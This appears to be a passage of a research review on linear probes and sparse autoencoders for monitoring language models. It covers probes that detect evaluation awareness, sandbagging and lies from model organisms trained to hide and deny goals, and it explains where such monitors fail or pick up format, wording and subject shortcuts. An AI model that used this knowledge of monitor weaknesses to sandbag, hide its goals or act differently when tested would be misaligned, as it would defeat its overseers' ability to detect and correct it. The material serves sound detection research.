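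In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on hidden states averaged over a model's whole reply to predict whether a separate safety classifier would label the exchange unsafe. Across six models, the average AUROC was 0.965 on one set of prompts and 0.886 on another. A reply that carries out a harmful request is probably harmful through much of its length, so this resembles the case of many weak signals. But the probes were trained to match the classifier's labels, which may be easier than identifying harm the classifier would miss.

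Attention pooling beat averaging more consistently on longer, more technical texts. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested several pooling rules with a score that focuses on false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent. On the six high-stakes datasets, whose texts averaged about 300 tokens, the mean beat attention in 7 of 18 comparisons across three models. The exchanges about chemical, biological and similar weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens. In the tests on chemical weapons, attention beat the mean in all 14 comparisons on Llama and Qwen. The subject changed along with the length, so dilution of the signal over more tokens is only one possible reason.

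Two biology tests suggest that the mean probe detects a text's topic better than it detects danger within that topic. In the first test, the harmless examples were everyday conversations, and the mean probe on the Gemma 2 model scored above 95. In the second, both the harmful and the harmless examples were about biology, and its score fell to 26. A topic affects words throughout a text, so the mean is well suited to detecting it, but a dangerous question may differ from a legitimate one on the same topic by a few words.

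### Single alarming words

The maximum is sensitive to isolated spikes, which real token scores can have but the worked cases left out by assuming bell-shaped noise. For example, a student's question about a disease might name a pathogen that also appears in many harmful requests, and a probe that reports its highest score could trigger an alarm on that one word. He and colleagues identified such spikes as a common cause of false alarms in probes that monitor a conversation while the model is still writing.

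Their solution was to average the K highest windows instead of taking only the highest one. If mₜ is the mean score of the 16 tokens ending at position t, the score for the text is

(m₍₁₎ + m₍₂₎ + … + m₍K₎) / K

where m₍₁₎ is the highest window mean, m₍₂₎ the second highest and so on. They used K = 8 and, during training, added a penalty for uneven scores in harmless texts.

On the harder biology test, this method scored 68 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 54 for softmax, the next best rule, and 20 for attention within rolling windows. Google DeepMind's team had selected that last rule for detecting cyberattacks, but its success there did not carry over to this test. On the chemistry tests, averaging the top windows helped much less, raising the score from 78.9 to 81.0. The penalty added another 0.7 points, while scores varied by 1 to 3 points across repeated training runs.

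The rule from He and colleagues makes a single word count for less, but it does not strictly require separate pieces of evidence. They describe it as requiring several windows to support an alarm, but a new window begins at every token, so neighbouring windows share most of their contents. One spike raises 16 windows in a row, each by a sixteenth of the spike's height, so all eight of the highest windows could contain the same word. The method still raised false alarms on long professional conversations, which contain many technical terms that cause such spikes.

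### Which tokens to include

A designer has to decide which tokens to pool before choosing a pooling rule. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose the tokens separately for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, then compared last-token, mean and attention pooling.

For deception, they trained probes on pairs of identical factual statements, cut off five words before the end. Within each pair, only an earlier instruction differed, telling the model to be either honest or deceptive. They excluded the instruction from the pool because a probe could have learned to recognise the word "deceptive". This left a median of six tokens per example. Those tokens were the same within each pair, so any signal had to come from context that the model had carried forward.

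The probes were then tested on new situations in which a model had a reason to lie. With logistic regression, a standard method of training a linear classifier, averaging over the reply gave an AUROC of 0.722, while using only the last token gave 0.571. A simpler probe, whose direction was the average hidden state for deceptive examples minus the average for honest ones, reached 0.696 from that same token. The last token therefore contained information about deception, and much of the drop came from what logistic regression had learned from it.

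The kind of deception affected the scores more than the pooling did. In one test set, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the background situation differed. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on this set. In the other set, the replies differed, and the best probe scored 0.706. The first set had only 54 examples, so its scores are less precise, but the gap is very large.

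Results for the other two behaviours depended on where the evidence was. For high-stakes conversations, the mean again did best on new data, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.755 for attention and about 0.69 for the last token. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the three probes that used the last token or attention did best, and the two that used the mean came last. The replies, which Bajwa and Poesio took from a dataset by Vennemeyer and colleagues, followed a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in" and then either Germany or Kyrgyzstan. Averaging mixed the one informative word with a dozen or so that were the same in both replies. In one example, the attention probe placed 38 per cent of its weight on the answer.

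Chat models mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens, which users don't see but which can affect the mean. These made up 53 per cent of the tokens in the high-stakes training examples. Bajwa and Poesio removed them because they were identical in both classes and diluted the signal. A probe that averages over all tokens is also more sensitive to differences in format between its training texts and the texts it monitors.

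Reading a single token sometimes works best. In Sarfati and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, a probe that read only the last token before the final answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.894 whether the answer would be correct. The best alternative, which used the probability the model assigned to the words in its response, reached 0.752. By that last token the model has done all its reasoning, so one hidden state can summarise the result.

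### Why the mean loses little in text embeddings

Mean pooling is also the usual way to make text embeddings, single vectors that represent whole texts so that software can search or compare them. It works well there even though very different sets of tokens could in principle have the same mean. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured how often the average hides such a difference.

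Their measure, called second-order collapse, compares the tokens of two texts in two ways. The first distance, d_μ, is a quarter of the squared distance between the means, after scaling each mean to length 1. The second, d_Σ, compares how the tokens are spread around their means. If hidden states had only one dimension, d_Σ would be a quarter of the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The degree of collapse is

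(1 − d_μ) d_Σ

If the means are close (d_μ = 0.1) and the spreads are far apart (d_Σ = 0.5), the collapse is 0.45. Raising d_μ to 0.8 lowers the collapse to 0.1, because the means already separate the texts.

Hara and colleagues compared all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. BERT, a language model from 2018, had an average collapse of 0.396. E5 and GTE, two embedding models that other researchers had built by training BERT further, scored 0.029 and 0.018. Across four families of models, the extra training reduced collapse in seven of eight cases.

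The main reason was that tokens from the same text had become more alike. If all the hidden states lie close to their mean, averaging them loses little of their spread. Each layer of these models mixes information between tokens, which tends to make them more alike, then adds back each token's earlier state, which keeps them distinct. In GTE's final layer, the spread around the mean was much smaller than in BERT's. Training may encourage this because embedding models are scored on their averaged vectors, and the network can learn to put useful information where averaging will preserve it.

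Models with less collapse also tended to do better on a standard set of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.68). The correlation is based on only 12 models, several of them closely related, and better training could have improved both measures independently. Collapse can also be low because a network makes its tokens nearly identical. Averaging them then loses little, but the network may already have discarded some of each token's details.

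There is no reason to expect the same protection in a chat model. Its training rewards accurate next-token predictions and, later, good replies, but not an informative average of its hidden states. The Gemini mean probe shows how much information averaging can lose in a network that has not adapted to it.

### Covariance pooling

A probe that averages products of numbers as well as the numbers themselves can recover some of what the mean loses. Suppose feature A means "instructions" and feature B means "poison". In one text, a token has both features and the next has neither. In another, one token has A and the next has B. Both features average 0.5 in each text, so a mean probe cannot distinguish the texts. But the product of A and B averages 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second.

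Covariance pooling applies this idea with learned combinations of features. Two matrices, L and R, each reduce a hidden state to k numbers, and the probe averages every product of a number from L with a number from R:

C = (1/n) Σ (Lᵀhₜ)(Rᵀhₜ)ᵀ

The result is a k by k table, from which a linear readout computes the final score.

If L and R pick out the same feature, the table includes the average of its square, which can separate one strong token from many weak ones. For the single token at 8σ, averaging the squared scores gives a d′ of about

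64 / √(2n)

This is 4.5 for 100 tokens, compared with 0.8 for the plain mean. For a million tokens, it falls to 0.045. Covariance pooling is still an average, so it delays the effect of dilution but doesn't prevent it.

In practice, the benefits have been modest. For the forecasting model, Sarfati and colleagues found that covariance probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well as attention probes, but gave more accurate probabilities. Attention probes were consistently overconfident. The covariance probe's confidence typically differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 4.4 percentage points, about half the gap for the model's own stated confidence.

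On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790 and a mean probe had 0.768. The mean probe's typical confidence gap was 5.4 points, compared with 28.7 for the model's stated confidence. The mean probe also had a higher AUROC than the stated confidence, but this difference was no longer statistically clear once the researchers excluded responses that revealed the answer partway through.

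## 2025 to 2026: probes that read format or wording

A probe can pool tokens well and score highly on new texts, yet detect something other than the property it is named for. This problem is especially clear in research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well during safety tests and differently afterwards. It could also sandbag, which means doing badly on purpose so that a test underestimates its abilities.

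Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts (requests from real users) in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe's direction was the average hidden state for one kind of training example minus the average for the other. One pair of examples used the same question, whether the model knew it was being evaluated, and differed only in whether the answer was yes or no. The researchers scored new prompts by mean pooling.

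Nguyen and colleagues made probes from six training sets at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the best layer for each set. On a public collection of test and deployment prompts, these six probes had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.83. The one they chose for further experiments reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for special-character count. This probe also classified between 37 and 100 per cent of the prompts in each of four deception datasets as tests. They suggested that safety tests may already look artificial to models.

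Length and special characters are two of many superficial cues. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that the test prompts in the same public collection were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts came from real users. A classifier that counted words and ignored their order separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to a test, and words such as "write" and "message" pointed to deployment. The word counter had an advantage over the probe because it was trained on labelled prompts from this collection. Still, its success means that a high score on this collection doesn't show whether a probe detects evaluation or multiple-choice questions. Nguyen and colleagues had already noticed that prompts classified as tests often contained more formatting, and that the probe could mistake users' maths questions for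 tests.

They also tested whether the model used the directions the probes had found. When they told it to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 per cent. Shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a note about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 per cent. This experiment gives little reason to think that the probes had found what the model relied on, although steering can also fail for other reasons, such as a poor choice of layer.

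### Changing the format but not the purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used four sets of prompts with Llama-3.1-8B to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. The first set was benchmark questions from standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The second was user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. The third was some of the user requests, which another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, for example by adding four possible answers. The fourth was tests in a conversational format, taken from the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

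An ordinary probe was trained only on benchmark questions and user requests, so purpose and format always changed together in its training data. A balanced probe was trained on all four sets. The last two columns show how many prompts each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
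| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe classified examples almost entirely by format. Its average accuracy on the two sets it had not trained on was about 3 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The brain decoders misled by vignetting had also fallen below chance when rings replaced wedges over a grating.

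Devbunova also ruled out some simpler explanations. The benchmark questions and user requests had matching lengths, so the ordinary probe could not have learned to use length. When the other model rewrote user requests in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. Some of the benchmark rewrites accidentally included answers, and removing these raised the share classified as tests from 55–70 per cent to 94–95 per cent. The results were similar at every layer tested, from 8 to 31.

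The balanced probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova concluded that the probe had learned the purpose of a prompt, but tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sets used in training, so it may have learned to recognise the sets instead. If the average hidden states of the four sets do not all lie in one plane, a flat boundary can divide them into any two groups. Training another probe to separate benchmark questions and user requests from the other two sets would help test this. That grouping has no meaning, so if the new probe did equally well, the balanced probe's accuracy would be no evidence that it had learned about purpose.

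Results on other datasets suggest that the balanced probe had not learned a general concept of testing. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. Harmful requests may not look like tests, but neither do the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, all of which the balanced probe had classified as tests.

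### The wording of the training prompts

Researchers can also control for format during training by building the probe from pairs of prompts that differ only in the situation they describe. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the average hidden state for one type of prompt from the average for the other, and used the resulting direction as a probe in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

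This direction was found without benchmark questions, so the probe could not have learned their format in training. But the test prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The two differ in format and style as well as purpose, and a direction found in well-matched pairs can still respond to such differences when applied to new texts.

Heidari and colleagues then compared the probe's scores with what the models wrote. Across prompts, the scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether a model mentioned being tested. For most models, scores from random directions correlated about as strongly. But steering the hidden states towards the evaluation side of the direction made models mention being tested more often. This shows that the direction can influence what a model writes, but not that hidden states move along it because the model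 has recognised a test.

The choice of wording also affects the probe's direction. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as deployment, then paired each evaluation wording with each deployment wording to make 36 probes, keeping the task text identical throughout. Probes built with the same wording but different tasks had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). For probes built with different wordings, the average similarity was only 0.37. About 27 per cent of the variation in direction was common to all the wordings, so they may share a real signal, but a probe built with any one wording would also capture much that the wordings don't all share.

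This matters for claims about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that it increases with size, but *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found trends that were irregular or decreased with size. In four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15.

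A correlation based on four models is normally very unreliable, but each wording gave nearly the same trend when Noël repeated the analysis on separate halves of the test prompts. The wording's effect was therefore not just noise. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Averaging over several wordings would help more than using more test prompts, which would barely help because each wording would still raise some models' scores relative to others.

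### When every label comes from one dataset

Another way to deal with format is to subtract it from the hidden states. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, with probes for three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They used 250 deductive problems from LogiQA, 250 inductive problems from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations, from αNLI. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

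Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each hidden state from the problem's dataset, its number of possible answers and the length of the model's response. After they subtracted these predictions from the hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. They concluded that the probe had relied entirely on format.

However, the accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the probe had relied on. Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, so telling the regression which dataset a problem came from also told it the correct label. For a problem with hidden state h, the subtraction leaves approximately

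r = h − (the average hidden state for that dataset)

Suppose the network had a neuron whose activation was 5 for every deductive problem and 0 for all others. Its average would be 5 in LogiQA and 0 in the other datasets. Subtracting each dataset's average would leave 0 for every problem, so a probe could no longer find the neuron, even though it had represented deduction perfectly. More generally, all three datasets have the same average after the subtraction, so a linear probe has no consistent difference between them to use.

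Freeman and colleagues ran a more informative test when they removed the radial map from V1 data. A voxel's position only partly predicted its preferred orientation, so some information could survive the removal. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may have removed a genuine signal, and suggest repeating it without the dataset as a predictor. That would remove less, but any remaining differences in vocabulary or subject would still coincide with the labels.

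Some of their other results do support their suspicion of the probe. A probe for the dataset was also 100 per cent accurate, as it had to be when the labels were equivalent. LogiQA and ARC both offer four answers, yet the probe could still separate them almost perfectly, so the number of answers was not the only possible cue. (They also report that a classifier using only the number of answers was 33.3 per cent accurate, and describe this as partial separation. That is chance level. Since only αNLI problems have two answers, a classifier that used this cue properly should reach about 67 per cent.)

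To test whether the model used the difference between the three groups, the researchers steered its hidden states from one group's average towards another's. This corrected 40 per cent of the wrong answers they tried it on, compared with 31.7 per cent for steering in random directions. The improvement over random steering was not statistically significant, but the test included at most 15 problems and could easily have missed a real effect. The experiment leaves open whether the model represents kinds of reasoning. Finding out would require several datasets for each kind, with the probe tested on a dataset that was not used to train it.

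### Removing the words that give the answer away

A text can also state the property that a probe is supposed to detect. If a system prompt tells a model to sandbag, or the model writes in its reasoning that it will, a probe may detect those words and miss a model that sandbags without mentioning it.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested whether probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour. Removing such text, including system prompts and written reasoning, reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 percentage points. The study also trained model organisms (models deliberately given a known flaw) to show a behaviour without putting it into words.

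| Behaviour | AUROC with the revealing text | AUROC on silent model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The two columns differ in model as well as text, and training a model organism can change how the model represents a behaviour. The missing words may therefore not explain the whole drop. The results from removing text don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

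*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger change in probes for malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes usually scored harmless requests as more malicious than the malicious ones. The scores still separated the two groups, since reversing them would give an AUROC above 0.90. The paper also compares harmless and malicious prompts that share the same vocabulary, which is a fairer test of whether a probe detects intent.

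### Recognising the writer

Honest and deceptive texts may come from different models even when they have the same format and contain no confessions. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained a sandbagging detector on embeddings of the models' written text rather than on their hidden states. It caught 89 per cent of the deceptive texts when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2 per cent when honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

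The detector had learned to recognise the models' writing. It could separate one model's honest answers from another's, which a detector that tracks only lying should not be able to do. A probe on hidden states could also learn to recognise writing style, since a model reading someone else's text may represent its style.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that researchers trust checks another model's work. The monitor tended to be suspicious of wrong answers, with a correlation of magnitude 0.66. A model can be wrong because it doesn't know the answer, so a test of lie detection needs to include honest mistakes.

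They had more success with a method that compares a model's answers to the same question in different contexts. It caught 67 per cent of sandbagging with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that lacks an ability should fail in much the same way however the question is phrased, whereas a model hiding an ability has to produce wrong answers deliberately, and may do so differently each time.

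Problems can remain even when all the texts come from one model. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, researchers got open models to lie in 12 kinds of situation, then trained the same models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out, so some of what the models learned was evidently specific to the training situations.

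### Lies with the same wording as honest answers

The strongest reply to these criticisms came in October 2026 from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes but believes to be false. They used a much more varied dataset and tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text alone.

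Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model reads it. Half the conversations contain a falsehood, and they are similar in length and number of messages to those that don't. Where models had written their own lies, the researchers added texts by other models so that authorship would not reveal the label.

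Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. The reply is false if it is "yes" after a lie or "no" after an honest answer. This makes it harder for a probe to detect lies from the reply alone or from the honesty of the earlier answer alone.

At test time, the researchers often added both replies to a conversation in turn and used the difference between the probe's scores:

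score = s("Yes") − s("No")

Suppose the probe gives −2 to "yes" and +2 to "no" after an honest answer, for a difference of −4. If unusual formatting adds 3 to both scores, they become 1 and 5, but the difference is still −4. The subtraction removes any effect of the text that is the same for both replies, but not effects that differ between them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues first tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to do something harmful while completing an ordinary task. On a set of 14 scenarios called SHADE-Arena, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 for harmful steps, and the best text monitor had 0.977. This comparison provides little evidence about unspoken deception, because the secret instructions were in the agent's prompt, where they could affect the hidden states, but the text monitors could not see them. Recognising the instructions would not have been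 enough for the probe, however, because the harmless steps before the first harmful one counted as negatives.

The more relevant test used eight model organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal it had learned to deny. Seven came from the UK AI Security Institute, and the researchers trained the eighth to promote Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. They asked each model about its own goal, which it falsely denied, and about the other models' goals, which it could honestly deny. They then removed the model's written reasoning and asked whether it had responded truthfully. They had trained the probes on each model's own hidden states from FIBS, without any of these denials.

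| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises work by apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
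| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The last column gives the share of lies caught at a threshold that flagged no more than 2 per cent of honest denials. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most lies at such a threshold. The self-report column is based on how much probability the model gave to admitting, rather than denying, that it had been untruthful, and requires no probe. Overall, this worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. The hidden states contained information about these lies, but much of it was also available from the model's output probabilities.

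These results seriously challenge the claim that probes depend on revealing text. The researchers selected lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden goal, but the probe's input was the conversation without that reasoning. Most AUROCs were still far above the 0.51 that *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reported for silent sandbagging.

A probe could also rely on the subject of the questions, because each model's false denials were all about its own goal and its honest ones were all about something else. For example, a probe that gave higher scores to questions about computer chips would seem to detect the lies about Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore compared two model organisms that denied the same goal, one falsely and the other honestly. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. This comparison controls for the subject, but the two models could also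 differ in other ways.

A further experiment kept the model and questions the same and changed only the line of the system prompt that gave the type of customer. The Bird Labs model had learned to pursue its goal only when the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. For a free customer, it behaved like the original model, so its denials were true.

| Type of customer | Denial of the Bird Labs goal | AUROC against honest denials of other goals | Denials flagged |
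|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | False | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | True | 0.745 | 2% |

The word "enterprise" alone cannot explain this result, because it also appeared in the prompts for honest denials of other goals. If the probe had relied mainly on the subject, it should also have flagged the free-tier denials. An AUROC of 0.745 is still well above chance, which suggests that the subject or some trace of the hidden goal affected the scores. Even so, this result is the best evidence in the study that a probe can respond to whether a statement is false for the model making it.

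This evidence comes from one model, and an unusually easy case. The researchers had trained it to imitate a copy of Qwen whose prompt stated the Bird Labs goal, so its hidden states may resemble those of a model with the goal in its prompt, which would make its lies more like the ones in FIBS.

The probe did worst on the model that answered maths questions wrongly. When the conversation began with an example of the model doing this, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal until the conversation included an example of it acting on that goal. But the example also put evidence of the behaviour into the text, so the higher score doesn't show how well the probe works without textual clues.

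Probes could also have used shortcuts in two other tests. In one, a hint led a model to change an answer it had previously given ten times out of ten. Most probes did very well on larger models, but a capable model's consistent answer is usually correct, so the changed answer was usually wrong and a probe that only detected wrong answers could also do well. In the other, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions. Another language model had labelled the answers by reading them, so the text must have contained enough clues for a reader without the same censorship to tell truth from falsehood.

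### Controls for each shortcut

The right control depends on what else could separate the two groups of texts.

| Possible shortcut | Control |
|---|---|
| Format | Test every combination of format and label, including combinations left out of training |
| Dataset | Use several datasets for each label and test on new ones |
| Revealing words | Remove them, or use the same vocabulary in both groups |
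| Writer | Use honest and deceptive texts from one model, and check that the detector cannot separate honest texts from two |
| Wrong answers | Include honest mistakes |
| Subject | Compare the same statement where it is true and where it is false |
| Wording of the training prompts | Repeat the experiment with several wordings and report every result |

A score also needs a fair baseline. Researchers often try a probe at every layer and report the best result, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to do well. Noël measured this effect in Manek's probes, whose direction was the average difference between paired hidden states a and b. For the control, Noël reversed a random selection of the pairs:

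d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each s is randomly +1 or −1. This keeps the same hidden states but destroys the consistent difference between tests and deployment. Noël then chose the best layer exactly as for the real probe, and counted a direction that ranked the prompts backwards as a success, since the original method did so too.

Across four models and two ways of presenting the prompts, the AUROCs of the meaningless directions were 70 to 116 per cent as far from 0.5, or chance, as those of the published probes. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the published probe's AUROC was 0.69, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.70 with one presentation and 0.72 with the other. In none of the four models did the published probe clearly beat the meaningless directions with both presentations.

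Nguyen and colleagues tested a random direction for comparison at only one layer, so its AUROC of 0.517 probably underestimates what a meaningless direction could reach after a search through all 80 layers. Their model was ten times the size of the largest one in Noël's test, and it is unknown whether its score of 0.816 would beat the stricter control.

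## 2025 to 2026: single features compared with whole-layer probes

Controls for format, wording and subject only work against shortcuts researchers have thought of. Sparse autoencoders might help with the rest, because they rewrite each hidden state as a short list of features that people can often name. A monitor could use those features in place of the hidden state, and researchers could use them to inspect an ordinary probe or to search a model for unsuspected behaviour. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

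### Detecting a known property

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text, they took the hidden state of Gemma-2-9B at the last token. Their feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the whole hidden state and four other standard classifiers.

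With so many methods, one will often score best on a task by luck, so the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with feature probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including feature probes slightly lowered the average AUROC. Feature probes gave no meaningful benefit with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Logistic regression also did better than feature probes on average when some training labels were wrong, and when the test texts differed from the training texts.

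In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks absent from training. The whole-layer linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on this new data. The team had expected features to do better, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. No single feature could fit even the training set. About 20 features together could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and several negative results from other groups.

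Two other comparisons had similar results. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which five supervised methods beat sparse autoencoder features. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, included feature probes in its 2025 study of deception. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was the best method in that study for separating deceptive replies from unrelated transcripts. Some tasks are too easy to show a difference. In *NeuroFilter* (2026), which concerns privacy violations by AI agents, the best feature probe was 99.58 per cent accurate and linear probes scored between 90 and 100 per cent.

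### What the dictionary leaves out

Any linear probe's score can be split into a part that passes through the dictionary and a part that does not. If dᵢ is the direction of dictionary entry i, zᵢ is its activation and e is the difference between the hidden state and its reconstruction, then

w · h = (w · d₁)z₁ + (w · d₂)z₂ + … + w · b + w · e

A monitor that receives only the features cannot use the last term. Smith and colleagues measured the effect of losing it by training a linear probe on the reconstructed hidden states. It scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original states on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. This probe could use everything the dictionary had kept, so at least part of the features' disadvantage came from information the dictionary had lost, not from using too few of its entries.

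The autoencoder's training explains how it could lose a useful signal. Take a feature of strength f whose direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. With the usual sparsity penalty, the best activation z minimises

(f − z)² + λz

The solution is z = f − λ/2, or zero if f is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the dictionary gives zero for any feature weaker than 0.2. Suppose that deceptive texts have a feature of strength 0.15 that honest texts lack, and that the noise along its direction has a standard deviation of 0.03. A supervised probe would separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly, with a d′ of 5, while the dictionary would give zero for both. The probe can detect this small difference because it is trained on labelled texts. The autoencoder is trained without labels to reconstruct the hidden state, so it encodes a difference only if that helps the reconstruction.

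Absorption can also hide a strong feature. Suppose one direction represents "weapons", another represents "explosives", and every text about explosives has both features. If the dictionary has a separate entry for each, a text about explosives activates both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. An entry that combined the two directions could rebuild the same hidden state alone, with a penalty of λ (or about 1.4λ if every entry must have length 1). The "weapons" entry then does not activate on texts about explosives. A linear probe along the weapons direction would detect these texts, while a monitor that relied on the "weapons" entry would miss them.

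Shi and colleagues describe a real case that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, where a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activated instead. A dictionary can also split one property among many features. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found a simple two-valued property spread over at least ten features, most of which activated on different small sets of prompts. Using more features can recover a split property, but only if the training examples include the cases that each feature covers.

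Some features are missing from the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. An accurate probe doesn't have to match one of the network's own features. Smith and colleagues suggest that their probe may have combined many concepts related to harm, which is good enough for detection.

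### Pooling features over a text

In their main tests, Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for features in detecting biology-related misuse, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Their baseline used each neuron's highest value in the same way, which put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a probe adds up two neurons, whose values are 3 and −3 at one token and −3 and 3 at another. The probe scores zero at both tokens but 6 on the two maxima, a signal that neither token contained.

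Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature probes reading only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Feature probes with maximum pooling won on 19.6 per cent when the baselines still read only the last token, but on 8.7 per cent once the baselines included attention probes, which can also use the whole text. These percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins among 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60, so the apparent advantage of pooled features may come from only a handful of datasets. Smith and colleagues found that maximum pooling helped only slightly on harmful requests. They thought the model might already gather the relevant information at the token that ends the user's turn.

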